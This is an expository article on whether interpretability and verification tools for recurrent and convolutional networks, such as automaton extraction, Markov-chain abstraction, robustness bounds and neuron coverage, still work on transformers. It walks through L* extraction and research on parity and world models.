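# Do analysis tools built for recurrent and convolutional networks work on transformers?

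## What the older tools need and what self-attention changes

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, which are tuned during training until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. People can train a network without learning how it works, so since the 1990s researchers have built tools to analyze trained networks. Some tools replace the network with a small machine that a person can read. Others prove that small changes to an input cannot change the answer, or measure how much of the network a set of tests has exercised. Most of this work concerned recurrent networks, which process text one symbol at a time, and convolutional networks, which mostly process images.

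*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which uses self-attention instead of recurrence and convolution. Large language models (LLMs), the systems that write text in chatbots, now use this design. Each older tool relied on some property of the networks of its time, and self-attention changes some of those properties a lot and others hardly at all.

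### Three architectures

A recurrent network reads a sequence $x_1, x_2, \dots$ one symbol at a time and keeps a vector of fixed length, its recurrent state, which it updates after each symbol:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The function $f$ is the same at every step. Everything the network retains from the first thousand symbols must be in $h_{1000}$, because step 1001 receives nothing else from earlier steps. A network that classifies strings applies one more function to the last state and outputs "accept" or "reject". Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, point out that such a network is already a deterministic state machine, though possibly one with infinitely many states, since the entries of $h_t$ are real numbers.

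A convolutional layer slides a small filter along its input. In one dimension, with a filter of width $k$, the output at position $i$ is

$$y_i = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, x_{i+j-1} + b\Big)$$

The weights $w_j$ and the constant $b$ are the same at every position and don't change after training. The layer computes a weighted sum at each position, then applies the activation $\sigma$ to each resulting number separately. The usual choice of $\sigma$ is ReLU, $\sigma(z) = \max(0, z)$.

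In self-attention, each position in the sequence produces three vectors by multiplying its current vector with learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. Stacking these as the rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ gives

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. For a single position it works like this. The network takes the dot product of that position's query with every position's key, which gives one score per position, and divides the scores by $\sqrt{d}$ to stop them growing with the length of the vectors. Softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, so that they become positive weights that sum to one. With three positions and scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights come out at about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output is the average of the three value vectors under those weights.

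Convolution and self-attention both take weighted sums. A convolution's weights are constants, whereas self-attention computes its weights from each input and then multiplies them by other quantities that also come from the input.

Each layer of the original transformer applies attention and then a feed-forward part, which consists of two linear maps with a ReLU between them. The feed-forward part acts on each position separately and is much like the networks the older tools were built for. The model also adds a position-dependent vector to each input, because attention alone does not account for word order.

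Vaswani and colleagues compared self-attention, recurrent and convolutional layers on a sequence of $n$ positions, each holding a vector of length $d$. O-notation describes how a quantity grows, leaving out constant factors.

| Layer | Computation per layer | Steps that must run in sequence | Longest path between two positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | $O(n \cdot d^2)$ | $O(n)$ | $O(n)$ |
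| Convolutional, width $k$ | $O(k \cdot n \cdot d^2)$ | $O(1)$ | $O(\log_k n)$ with spaced-out filters |
| Self-attention | $O(n^2 \cdot d)$ | $O(1)$ | $O(1)$ |

The short paths in the last column were a selling point because they make connections between distant words easier to learn. They also make the network harder to analyse, because after one layer every output can depend on every input.

### Encoders, decoders and the stored keys and values

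Two main forms of transformer matter here. In an encoder-only transformer, such as BERT, every position can use information from every other position, earlier or later. These models suit classification. A special marker goes in front of the sentence, and a classifier reads the marker's final vector. The computation has no step that takes in one more symbol. If the sentence gets a word longer, the network runs again from the start, and nearly every vector inside it may change.

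Decoder-only transformers, such as the GPT and Llama models, apply a mask so that position $t$ can draw only on positions up to $t$. The mask sets the scores for later positions to minus infinity, so softmax gives them zero weight. These models generate text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The network outputs a probability for every possible next token, a program picks one and appends it, and the network runs again on the longer text. This repeats until the program picks a token that marks the end.

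Thanks to the mask, the keys and values of earlier positions never change as the text grows. Implementations therefore store them instead of recomputing them, in what engineers call the key-value cache. Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*, write the cache of one layer as something the network updates at each step by adding a row:

$$(K_t, V_t) = \left(\binom{K_{t-1}}{k_t}, \binom{V_{t-1}}{v_t}\right)$$

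*Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) goes further and writes the whole decoding process as $(h_t, o_t) = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, where $h_t$ is the cache across all layers and $o_t$ is the output vector for the current step. This is almost exactly the recurrent formula, except that $h_t$ grows with the number of tokens. For LLaMA-2-7B, Oren and colleagues report 0.15 gigabytes of memory for 256 tokens and 2.18 gigabytes for 4,096. A recurrent state would use the same amount of memory in both cases.

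The term "hidden state" causes a lot of confusion. It usually means a vector of activations at one layer and one position, which both recurrent networks and transformers have. In a simple recurrent network, the hidden state is also the recurrent state, which carries information from earlier inputs forward, but no single hidden state does this in a transformer.

### Four families of tools

**Automaton extraction** tries to replace the network with a deterministic finite automaton (DFA). A DFA consists of a finite alphabet $\Sigma$, a finite set of states $S$, a start state $s_0$, a set of accepting states $F \subseteq S$ and a transition function $\delta: S \times \Sigma \to S$ that gives one next state for each state and symbol. The DFA reads a string one symbol at a time and accepts the string if the last state is in $F$. For example, a DFA with two states can accept exactly the strings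 of $a$'s and $b$'s with an even number of $a$'s by switching states on each $a$ and staying in the same state on each $b$. A regular language is the set of all strings that some DFA accepts. Correctly nested brackets of unlimited depth are not a regular language, because tracking the depth would take infinitely many states.

To extract a DFA from a recurrent network, one groups the network's infinitely many states into finitely many. An early method by Omlin and Giles, which Weiss and colleagues describe, divides each dimension of the state vector into $q$ equal intervals and treats each resulting cell as a state. With $q = 2$, the networks in the original demonstration, which had 8 hidden values, have 256 cells, but a network with 100 hidden values has about $10^{30}$, so the method scaled poorly even before transformers existed. Weiss and colleagues instead learn the DFA by querying the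 network with the L* algorithm, and they split a group of states only when a specific input shows that the group is too coarse.

All of this depends on the fact that if two strings bring a recurrent network to the same state, the network will treat every continuation of them identically, which is why merging states makes sense. Self-attention removes this guarantee in an encoder-only model. Even if two sentences have the same final vector, their vectors may differ once the same word is added to both. Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) acknowledge this in *Automata Extraction from Transformers* and describe the transitions in their method as a simulation. In a decoder, equal caches do guarantee equal continuations, but two strings of different lengths never have equal caches, and there is no obvious way to measure the distance between such caches.

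**Trace abstraction** requires less. The analyst runs the network on many inputs, records the trace of hidden states for each, groups similar hidden states into abstract states, and counts how often one abstract state follows another. The result is typically a discrete-time Markov chain (DTMC), which has a finite set of states, a start state, and a fixed probability for each transition. If the recorded traces leave state A 40 times and go to state B 30 of those times, the probability of that transition is 0.75. The chain summarises what the network did on the recorded inputs but does not guarantee what it will do on others.

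This method needs only a sequence of vectors, and a transformer generating text produces one at every layer. However, the transitions between states explain less in a transformer than in a recurrent network. In a recurrent network, the current state and the next symbol together determine the next state. Self-attention makes the next hidden state also depend on the keys and values of all earlier positions, so a chain over single hidden states leaves out part of the cause. The difference is one of degree, because grouping states already discarded information in the recurrent case.

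**Bounding methods** are used to prove properties of a network. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) states the usual problem, which is to show that the correct class scores higher than any other class for every input within distance $\epsilon$ of a given input. Testing cannot prove this because there are infinitely many such inputs. Abstract interpretation can prove it by computing with sets of values instead of single values.

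A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property true, and complete if it confirms every true property. A program that always returns "don't know" is sound but not complete. A verifier that is both must decide every case correctly, which is NP-hard even for simple ReLU networks, so no known method stays fast on all cases as networks grow. Most practical verifiers are therefore sound but incomplete.

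The sets are manageable in older networks because the nonlinear steps act on one number at a time. If $z$ lies between −1 and 2, then $\max(0,z)$ lies exactly between 0 and 2. Self-attention multiplies uncertain quantities with each other. Suppose a query entry and a key entry both equal the same uncertain number $x$, somewhere between −1 and 1. Their product is $x^2$, which lies between 0 and 1. A method that stores only the two separate ranges has to allow for −1 times 1, so it gives a range from −1 to 1. That range is still sound, but it is twice as wide as it should be, and the extra width carries into the next operation. Softmax makes this worse, because separate ranges for the weights don't capture that the weights sum to one.

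Self-attention weakens the property but, I think, does not remove it. Something else had already weakened it before self-attention.

LSTM networks, a kind of recurrent network, also multiply uncertain quantities in their gates, and verifiers for them existed before 2020. Transformers contain many more such products, and their attention layers connect all positions in a sentence. A verifier therefore has to track the whole sentence at each attention layer, rather than just the previous state and one new symbol as in a recurrent step. Existing methods can handle the feed-forward parts.

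**Neuron coverage** measures how many of a network's units a set of tests has activated. The idea comes from ordinary software testing, where a test suite that never runs half of the code reveals little about that half. *LUNA* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023) mentions an early example, DeepXplore, a testing framework by Pei and colleagues that combines neuron coverage with differential testing (running several networks on the same input and looking for disagreement). Counting units makes sense only if a unit is the same thing from one input to the next, and the count is informative only if the unit's activity has a reasonably stable meaning.

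Transformers still have feed-forward units, 2,048 per layer in the original model. But each unit now yields one value per token, so anyone measuring coverage has to decide whether a unit that fires on one token out of 500 counts as covered. Convolutional filters raise a similar question because they yield a value at each position. Attention weights are harder to handle because they form an $n \times n$ table whose size changes with the length of the text, which leaves no fixed list to check. Stable meaning was also an assumption about convolutional networks, and the attention formula neither supports nor refutes it.

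### Where the question came from

Two works from 2023 raised the question in roughly its present form. One is LUNA, a framework for analysing LLMs through simplified state models. Song and colleagues motivated it by saying that this kind of model-based analysis had proved widely useful for earlier deep networks, but that its effectiveness for LLMs was "still unknown". They particularly questioned whether an LLM's hidden states help to interpret its behaviour, and how far a traditional probabilistic model such as a discrete-time Markov chain (DTMC) can explain the generation process.

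In *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023), Huang, Ruan and colleagues asked how to extend verification and validation to LLMs. These techniques check that a system meets its specification and serves its purpose. Engineers had already carried them over from software and hardware to machine learning, mainly to convolutional image classifiers. Huang, Ruan and colleagues found a "conspicuous absence of research" on verifying LLMs. They expected methods that work through a network's parameters to fail in practice on models that large, so they recommended methods that use only inputs and outputs.

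Scale is a separate problem from self-attention. Huang and colleagues also list non-determinism, meaning that the same prompt can yield different answers. That randomness mostly enters after the network has computed its probabilities, when a program draws the next token from them, so it complicates tests of generated text much more than it complicates a bound on the probabilities. Song and colleagues list model size and open-ended output alongside self-attention. When a tool fails on an LLM with billions of parameters, any of these could be the cause. Experiments on small transformers separate the causes better but provide less evidence about the systems people use.

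The gap the survey described remains. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) still covers only encoders and gives sentiment classification as its example application.

### Three tests

"It works on transformers" can mean at least three things, and it helps to ask about them separately.

- Does the tool run? It has to accept a transformer as input and finish in reasonable time, perhaps after some modification.
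- Does it keep its guarantee? This depends on what the guarantee was. A sound verifier should stay sound. The method of Weiss and colleagues promised less: a concrete input justifies every separate state of the extracted DFA, but nothing ensures that the DFA and the network agree on all strings. Trace abstraction and neuron coverage offered no proof about untested inputs in the first place.
- Is the result useful? A DFA should agree with the network on new strings and be small enough to read. A Markov chain should help to detect bad outputs, higher coverage should go with finding more faults, and a proven bound should cover changes that could actually occur.

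Interval bound propagation, the simplest bounding method, pushes a separate range for each number through the network, as in the $x^2$ example. Shi and colleagues ran it on small transformers that classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative, letting the vector of one word vary. They measured the certified radius, the largest change for which the verifier can prove that the answer stays the same. For the most sensitive word in a three-layer model, averaged over ten reviews, interval propagation certified a radius of only $4.3 \times 10^{-10}$, while their own method certified 0.042. In a search through the vocabulary, the nearest word that flipped the answer was at a distance of 0.826.

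So interval propagation runs and gives a valid bound, but that bound is about two billion times smaller than the distance to that word. For practical purposes, the region it covers contains only the original sentence. Depth explains much of this, since the same method certified a bound of $1.4 \times 10^{-4}$ with one layer and $1.4 \times 10^{-7}$ with two.

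## Whether a transformer has a state that an automaton can describe

Automaton extraction and trace abstraction both replace a network with a machine that moves between states, so the network needs something that can serve as a state. The natural requirement is that the state be sufficient, meaning that once you know it, also knowing the earlier input doesn't help you predict what the network will do. Let $h(s)$ be the vector an analyst records after the network reads the string $s$. That vector is sufficient if, whenever $h(s) = h(s')$, the network gives the same output on $sx$ and $s'x$ for every continuation $x$.

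A recurrent state is sufficient by design, since the network passes nothing else forward. In a decoder-only transformer, the last hidden state can be insufficient. For example, suppose a decoder has one layer, no position vectors, and an alphabet of $a$, $b$ and $c$. At a $b$, the layer attends only to $b$'s. At a $c$, it attends to any earlier $a$, or to the $c$ itself if there is no $a$. (Softmax weights are never exactly zero in theory, but computers round very small ones to zero.) The last hidden state is the same after $ab$ and $bb$, because in both cases it is an average over identical $b$'s. If a $c$ is then added to each string, the outputs can differ, because the layer attends to the $a$ in $abc$ but only to the $c$ itself in $bbc$. The information about the $a$ is in the key-value cache at position 1, so an analyst who records only the last hidden state misses it.

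A trained transformer may still have a sufficient hidden state. It has to predict the next token from the last position, so training may well produce a good summary of the text there, although the architecture doesn't guarantee one.

### A finite chain whose states are strings

*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) argues, by contrast, that a language model is a Markov chain with finitely many states. Every deployed language model has a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a context window of $K$ tokens, the longest input it accepts. The probabilities for the next token depend only on the tokens in the window, so each possible input string can count as a state. From a string shorter than $K$ tokens, the chain appends the new token. From a string of $K$ tokens, it drops the oldest token and appends the new one. The equivalence is exact as long as the program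 reruns the network on those $K$ tokens, and it holds for any architecture.

The number of non-empty strings is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} V^i = \frac{V(V^K-1)}{V-1}$$

With $V=2$ and $K=3$, this gives $2+4+8 = 14$ states. The state 01 leads to 010 or 011, and the state 011 leads to 110 or 111. Each state has two successors, so 28 of the 196 entries in the 14 × 14 transition matrix are non-zero. Zekri and colleagues built this matrix for a small GPT-like network. They trained the network on a sequence of 40 digits in which each digit depended on whether the sum of the previous three was even, then prompted it with all 14 strings and recorded its probabilities for the next digit.

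With $V = 50{,}000$ and $K = 2{,}048$, roughly the values for OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020, there are about $50{,}000^{2048} \approx 10^{9{,}623}$ states, because the longest strings dominate the sum. Zekri and colleagues give about $10^{9{,}632}$ non-zero transitions for GPT-3 itself, compared with $5 \times 10^{11}$ tokens of training text.

A model of this size still settles a point of principle. Nobody can say that a transformer with a fixed window is beyond the reach of finite-state machines, and the undecidability results that come up under exact verification need some idealisation that removes the limit. Zekri and colleagues also prove that the chain has a unique stationary distribution, meaning that if the model generates text for long enough, the share of time it spends in each state settles to fixed values that don't depend on the prompt. They even bound how fast this happens. After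 $n \geq K$ steps, each entry of the $n$-step transition matrix is within

$$(1-2\varepsilon)^{\lfloor n/K \rfloor - 1}$$

of its limit, where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest probability of getting from one full-length string to another in $K$ steps.

The bound shows that the principle guarantees little in practice. There are $V^K$ full-length strings, and the probabilities of reaching them sum to one, so $\varepsilon$ is at most $V^{-K}$. At GPT-3's size the bound therefore stays above one half until the model has generated more than $10^{9{,}626}$ tokens, whereas the toy model converged after about 300 steps.

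A more serious problem is that the chain merges almost no strings. Filling in its table requires running the network on every string, so the table only records outputs the network has already given. A DFA that accepts strings with an even number of $a$'s is useful because it puts infinitely many strings into two states. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, two strings belong in the same state of the smallest DFA if and only if every continuation is accepted after both or rejected after both. So whether an automaton can usefully describe a transformer depends on how many different strings the transformer treats alike.

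### Shortcuts instead of steps

It helps to know whether transformers can compute what an automaton computes before asking whether trained ones merge histories. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied the task of reading $T$ symbols and giving the automaton's state after each one, $q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t)$. A recurrent network can store $q_t$ in its recurrent state and apply $\delta$ once per symbol. A transformer with $T$ layers could apply $\delta$ once per layer, but real transformers have far fewer layers than tokens to read.

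A transformer can imitate an automaton in fewer sequential steps than there are input symbols. Each symbol defines a function from states to states. For parity, which is whether a bit string has an odd or even number of 1s, the symbol 1 flips the state and 0 keeps it. Because composing functions is associative, the network can first compose neighbouring symbols' functions in pairs, then compose pairs of pairs, and so on. Seven rounds are enough for 100 symbols, since $2^7 = 128$. Liu and colleagues prove that for every finite automaton, some transformer imitates it on inputs of length $T$ with depth $O(\log T)$ and a width that grows only polynomially with the number of states.

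For a large class of automata, called solvable after a notion from group theory, the depth does not grow with $T$. The proof breaks the automaton down into counters that wrap around and memory cells that later symbols can overwrite, and a single transformer layer can simulate either of these. Automata that contain all permutations of five objects are not solvable. Constant depth is impossible for them unless two classes of computational problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, are equal, and the usual conjecture is that they aren't.

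Transformers can compute regular languages, at least up to a given length, but the vectors inside a shortcut are not the automaton's states. After two rounds of pairing, a hidden state describes how four consecutive symbols would change any state of the automaton. In the one-layer solution for parity, attention averages all the bits, which amounts to counting the 1s, and the feed-forward part then maps the count to odd or even. Before that last step, the network represents 12 ones and 14 ones differently, although both put the automaton in the same state. An analyst who clustered hidden states at this point would find a counter with dozens of values instead of a two-state automaton.

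Liu and colleagues then trained GPT-2-like models with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best model got above 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind, including the automata that are hard in theory at constant depth. These results are the best of 20 training runs, and training was unstable, with accuracy sometimes falling partway through.

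The learned solutions were brittle, as one would expect if they relied on counting the 1s. The training strings for parity had 1s and 0s equally often, so nearly all of them contained close to 50 1s. When the researchers changed the share of 1s in the test strings, accuracy fell on exactly the counts that had been rare in training. Accuracy also dropped sharply on strings longer than those in training. An LSTM, the recurrent network used for comparison, stayed perfect in both tests. An automaton extracted from such a transformer might match its behavior very well on ordinary strings but mispredict it on unusual ones.

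### Why parity is hard

Parity needs only a two-state DFA, and it is the standard example of an easy language that transformers struggle with. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, gave the first proofs of this difficulty. One concerns hard attention, a simplification in which each position attends only to the position with the highest score. Hahn fixes a small share of the input symbols so that they attract the attention of the first layer, then does the same for each later layer. The output then depends on at most $c$ of the remaining symbols, where $c$ does not depend on the string's length. Flipping any other unfixed bit changes the parity but not the output.

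Ordinary soft attention can take in every bit because it spreads its weights, but this gives each bit little influence. Without layer normalisation, a step that rescales each vector to a standard size, flipping one of $n$ bits changes the output at the other positions by an amount that shrinks like $1/n$. As strings get longer, the scores for strings with an odd number of 1s therefore get closer to the scores for strings with an even number.

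In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) built a transformer by hand that recognises parity with perfect accuracy, using layer normalisation to amplify the small differences. They also tried to reach such a solution by training, but failed. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) gives another construction, with three layers.

Hahn and Rofin (2024) gave an explanation in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*. They measure a function's average sensitivity, which for yes-or-no functions is the average number of input bits that would change the answer if flipped. For parity on $n$ bits it is $n$, because flipping any bit changes the answer. For majority (are there more 1s than 0s?) it grows like $\sqrt{n}$, and for "is the first bit a 1?" it is 1. Their main theorem is about shifting all the network's parameters slightly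 in a random direction. If the network computes parity exactly, with outputs of +1 and −1, and is wide enough for its depth, then however small the shift, the mean squared change in the output is at least about 1 on long enough inputs. The change would be the same size if the output collapsed to zero. For majority, the same lower bound goes to zero as inputs get longer.

So transformers that compute parity exist, but a small change to their parameters makes them compute something quite different. Gradient descent moves through the parameters in small steps, so it has trouble finding such a solution or staying at it. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) takes up the same idea and links the difficulty to the feed-forward part, which has to approximate a function that oscillates with the count. The theorem is about inputs whose length goes to infinity, so it doesn't conflict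 with the good results Liu and colleagues got at a fixed length of 100.

### Machines that never go back

In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, Li and Cotterell (2025) determine exactly which languages one idealised transformer can recognise at all input lengths. This transformer uses soft attention and stores numbers at a fixed precision, as real computers do. It has no position vectors, and each position can attend only to earlier positions, not to itself.

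Such transformers recognise exactly the languages definable in a small fragment of linear temporal logic, a logic for statements about sequences. A formula in the fragment can test which symbol stands at a position, combine tests with "and" and "not", and use one operator, $\Diamond$. The formula $\Diamond\varphi$ is true at a position if $\varphi$ was true at some earlier position. Evaluated just past the end of a string, $\Diamond(b \wedge \Diamond a)$ means that the string has a $b$ with an $a$ somewhere before it. The fragment can't express "immediately before" or count modulo two.

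The restriction comes from rounding. Softmax weights sum to one, and fixed-precision arithmetic has a smallest positive number, so only a limited number of weights can be non-zero. Attention can therefore detect whether something occurred earlier, but it can't add up contributions from arbitrarily many positions.

Li and Cotterell also translate the logic into automata, which is the version that matters for extraction. The languages are those whose smallest DFA is partially ordered, meaning that once the machine leaves a state, it never returns. This excludes the parity machine, which goes back and forth between its two states, and the machine for $(ab)^*$ (the strings $ab$, $abab$ and so on).

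Li and Cotterell's result is about one fixed network that handles inputs of all lengths. It is consistent with Liu and colleagues' one-layer transformer for parity, which grows with the input because its feed-forward part needs more units to handle higher counts.

Li and Cotterell trained idealised five-layer transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. The best of 15 runs reached 52.1% accuracy on parity, hardly better than guessing, and the best on $(ab)^*$ reached 87.7%. The best run reached 100% on all five languages inside the fragment. LSTMs reached 100% on every language.

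A further experiment used three of the languages and had the transformers predict the next symbol:

- In LDP-1, the first $a$ splits the string. One symbol may not occur before it, and another may not occur after it. The DFA has two states and never goes back.
- LDP-2 follows the same pattern with two splitting symbols and three states.
- RDP-1 mirrors LDP-1, but the *last* $a$ splits the string. A machine reading from left to right can't know which $a$ is the last. If it has seen an $a$ and then reads a symbol that may only come before the last one, it must return to its start state and wait for another $a$.

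The transformers predicted LDP-1 and LDP-2 perfectly. On RDP-1, the best run predicted 98.3% of the symbols correctly, and the average run 73.6%. If errors were independent, a model with 98.3% accuracy would predict only about 18% of 100-symbol strings without an error.

Li and Cotterell then used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a given fact from a network's hidden states. They trained the probes to predict the DFA's current state from the outputs of all layers at one position. For LDP-1 and LDP-2, the outputs for different states were linearly separable. For RDP-1 they were mixed together, and even a nonlinear probe couldn't classify them perfectly. So some transformers do have hidden states that correspond to an automaton's states, and theory gives some idea of when to expect this.

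It is less clear how far this applies to ordinary language models. These models do have position vectors, and Li and Cotterell say the exact power of the common kinds is unknown. Most of these models also let each position attend to itself, which slightly weakens the idealised model.

The theorem also doesn't explain why the trained models failed on parity. Its proof relies on attention weights rounding to zero, but the test strings were short enough that attention could cover all earlier positions without this happening. The steep loss that Hahn and Rofin describe around solutions to parity seems a better explanation.

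### Whether trained models merge equivalent histories

The Myhill–Nerode condition can also be used to test trained models. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies it to models trained or prompted on sequences from a domain whose rules form a known DFA. The test has two parts. Compression measures whether the model allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. Distinction measures whether, when two sequences lead to different states, the model allows the continuations that tell the states apart after the right sequence and not after the other. A model allows a continuation if it gives each token in it a probability above a threshold, usually 0.01.

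A simpler check is whether the model's next token is legal, but this can be very misleading. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which players drop disks into seven columns that each hold up to 1,000 disks, and any column that isn't full is a legal move. A model that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states.

Their main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence began with an origin and a destination, followed by directions such as "north" or "east". A state is the current intersection and the destination. They trained transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters on three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths on maps with slightly altered distances, and random walks.

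| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction (precision) | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Altered shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

In the last row, a probe could read the current intersection from the hidden state 99% of the time. Yet for half the tested pairs of routes that led to the same place, the model allowed different continuations. The hidden state contained the automaton's state, but the model's behaviour also depended on the route taken. A high probe score is therefore weak evidence that an automaton describes the model.

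The compression score is harsh because each pair of sequences scores either 1 or 0. A single continuation that falls just above the threshold after one sequence and just below it after the other reduces the pair's score to 0. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences* (2026) criticises the dependence on thresholds and proposes a method that avoids it.

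Still, the failures had practical effects. Vafa and colleagues forced the models to take random detours. With detours at 1% of the steps, the shortest-path model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. The random-walk model, which had scored better on both tests, still produced valid routes 74% of the time with detours at 75% of the steps.

Training data made a similar difference in the board game Othello. A model trained on synthetic games did well on both tests, whereas one trained on championship games treated two openings that lead to the same board as different in most cases. Broad, random data seems to make transformers more likely to merge sequences that lead to the same state, perhaps because it contains many such sequences.

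Large language models did poorly too. Vafa and colleagues gave eight models from 2023 and 2024 a puzzle about seating three people, where the state is the set of arrangements still possible. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression. The highest compression score was 0.53, from Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters. These results may not hold for newer models.

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) trained language models to follow objects as a series of swaps rearranges them, and found two internal mechanisms. One composes stretches of the sequence, much like the logarithmic shortcut. The other first computes whether the whole rearrangement is odd or even, which rules out some of the possible final orders, and then composes stretches. Both mechanisms give the same answers when they work, so a single automaton could describe the behaviour of models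 using either one, even though the models' hidden states would cluster differently.

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) used hidden Markov models (HMMs) in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*. An HMM is a Markov chain whose states are hidden. At each step, the chain moves and emits a visible symbol, with fixed probabilities. The best possible predictor keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each hidden state, and updates it after every symbol. The belief is a sufficient state that is also small and recursive, so it is the kind of state an analyst would hope to find.

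The researchers gave 12 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters long symbol sequences from 75 different hidden Markov models (HMMs). In most cases, the models' predictions approached the best possible predictions as the sequence grew. In Qwen-3-1.7B, a linear probe with enough dimensions could recover the correct belief about the HMM's hidden state almost perfectly from the second layer on.

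To test whether the model used what the probe had found, Dai and colleagues then replaced activations from one run with those from another and checked whether the prediction changed accordingly. It did in later layers, but not in the first three layers for HMMs that change slowly and emit noisy symbols, even though the probe recovered the belief well there. A probe also recovered the belief in OLMo-2-1B, but no replacement changed the prediction as it should have.

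The models behaved as if they predicted from a window of the last few symbols, with weights that they adjusted to the sequence as they read it. This account is simpler than belief tracking, and it fitted best. In a one-layer transformer trained on a single HMM with three symbols, attention fell mostly on recent tokens, and windows longer than about six symbols added little. There are only $3^6 = 729$ windows of six symbols, so a Markov chain over short strings should describe that network quite well. The pre-trained models are harder to describe this way because they fit their weights to the whole sequence so far, and the window alone therefore doesn't determine their predictions. These results come from artificial sequences with at most eight distinct symbols and may not hold for ordinary text.

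### States written into the text

A transformer that generates text can also keep a state in the text it writes, which then serves the same purpose as a recurrent state. Suppose a model has to find the parity of 1011 and writes down the running parity after each bit: 1, 1, 0, 1. At each step it needs only the last digit it wrote and the next input bit, so a table with four entries gives the next digit, and the table is the same at every step.

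Liu and colleagues trained transformers this way, combining a scratchpad (text where the model writes intermediate results) with a bias that makes attention favour recent tokens. The models remained perfectly accurate on longer strings and on strings with unusual numbers of 1s, where the shortcut models had failed. This is consistent with theory. Hahn and Rofin note that the steep loss landscape around parity disappears when the model has a scratchpad, because no single step is sensitive to more than a couple of bits. Li and Cotterell leave intermediate steps out of their characterisation because earlier work had shown that such steps let transformers compute more.

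A written state is convenient for building an automaton because it is discrete, anyone can read it, and it needs no clustering. In the parity example, one could write down the two-state machine directly from the transcript.

The difficulty is that earlier tokens stay in the key-value cache, and the model can keep using them whatever it has written. The bias towards recent tokens discouraged this in Liu and colleagues' models, but a model trained without it may compute something other than what it writes. Free-form reasoning also has no fixed list of states, so someone has to decide which sentences count as the same state. A direct test would be to change the written state halfway through and see whether the model continues from the changed value or from the original input.

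## Extracting automata with queries and counterexamples

Anyone can give a transformer a string and see whether it accepts, even if nobody can find a usable state inside the model. Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, needs little more than that. It learns a DFA by querying a "teacher" about the language, and a trained network can serve as the teacher.

### How L* builds a DFA

The learner may ask the teacher whether a given string belongs to the language (a membership query) or whether a proposed DFA accepts exactly the strings in that language (an equivalence query). If the DFA doesn't, the teacher must return a counterexample, which is a string the DFA gets wrong.

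L* records the answers to its membership queries in an observation table. Each row stands for a string read so far, each column stands for a possible continuation, and each cell shows whether the combined string belongs to the language. Strings with different rows must lead to different states, but strings with the same row can share a state until a new column separates them. L* is therefore checking the Myhill–Nerode condition on a few continuations instead of all of them.

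For example, suppose the target language is the set of strings of $a$'s and $b$'s with an even number of $a$'s. The learner starts with the empty string, written ε, as its only state and its only column. It queries ε, $a$ and $b$, and gets yes, no and yes. The row for $a$ matches no existing state, so $a$ becomes a second state, and the learner queries $aa$ and $ab$ to find that state's transitions.

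| String | Followed by nothing |
|---|---|
| ε (state) | yes |
| $a$ (state) | no |
| $b$ | yes |
| $aa$ | yes |
| $ab$ | no |

The table is now closed, meaning that adding any symbol to a state gives a string with the same row as some state. It also has to be consistent, so if two states have the same row, adding the same symbol to both must again give equal rows. The learner can then build a DFA from the table. State ε accepts and state $a$ rejects, the symbol $a$ switches between them, and $b$ changes nothing. The teacher confirms that this DFA is correct after five membership queries.

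This language is too easy to produce a counterexample. Suppose the teacher instead has in mind the strings whose number of $a$'s is divisible by 3. Only one cell of the table changes, because $aa$ now gets a no. The learner concludes that reading an $a$ in state $a$ leads back to state $a$, and it proposes a DFA that accepts only strings with no $a$ at all. The teacher returns $aaa$, which belongs to the language although the DFA rejects it. The learner then adds a piece of the counterexample, its last $a$, as a new column:

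| String | Followed by nothing | Followed by $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| ε | yes | no |
| $a$ | no | no |
| $aa$ | no | yes |

The rows for $a$ and $aa$ now differ, so $aa$ becomes a third state. After the learner fills in that state's transitions, its second proposed automaton is correct.

L* always proposes a minimal DFA, and its running time grows polynomially with the number of states. The teacher's task is harder, because it must compare each proposed DFA with the true language on infinitely many strings.

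### A recurrent network as the teacher

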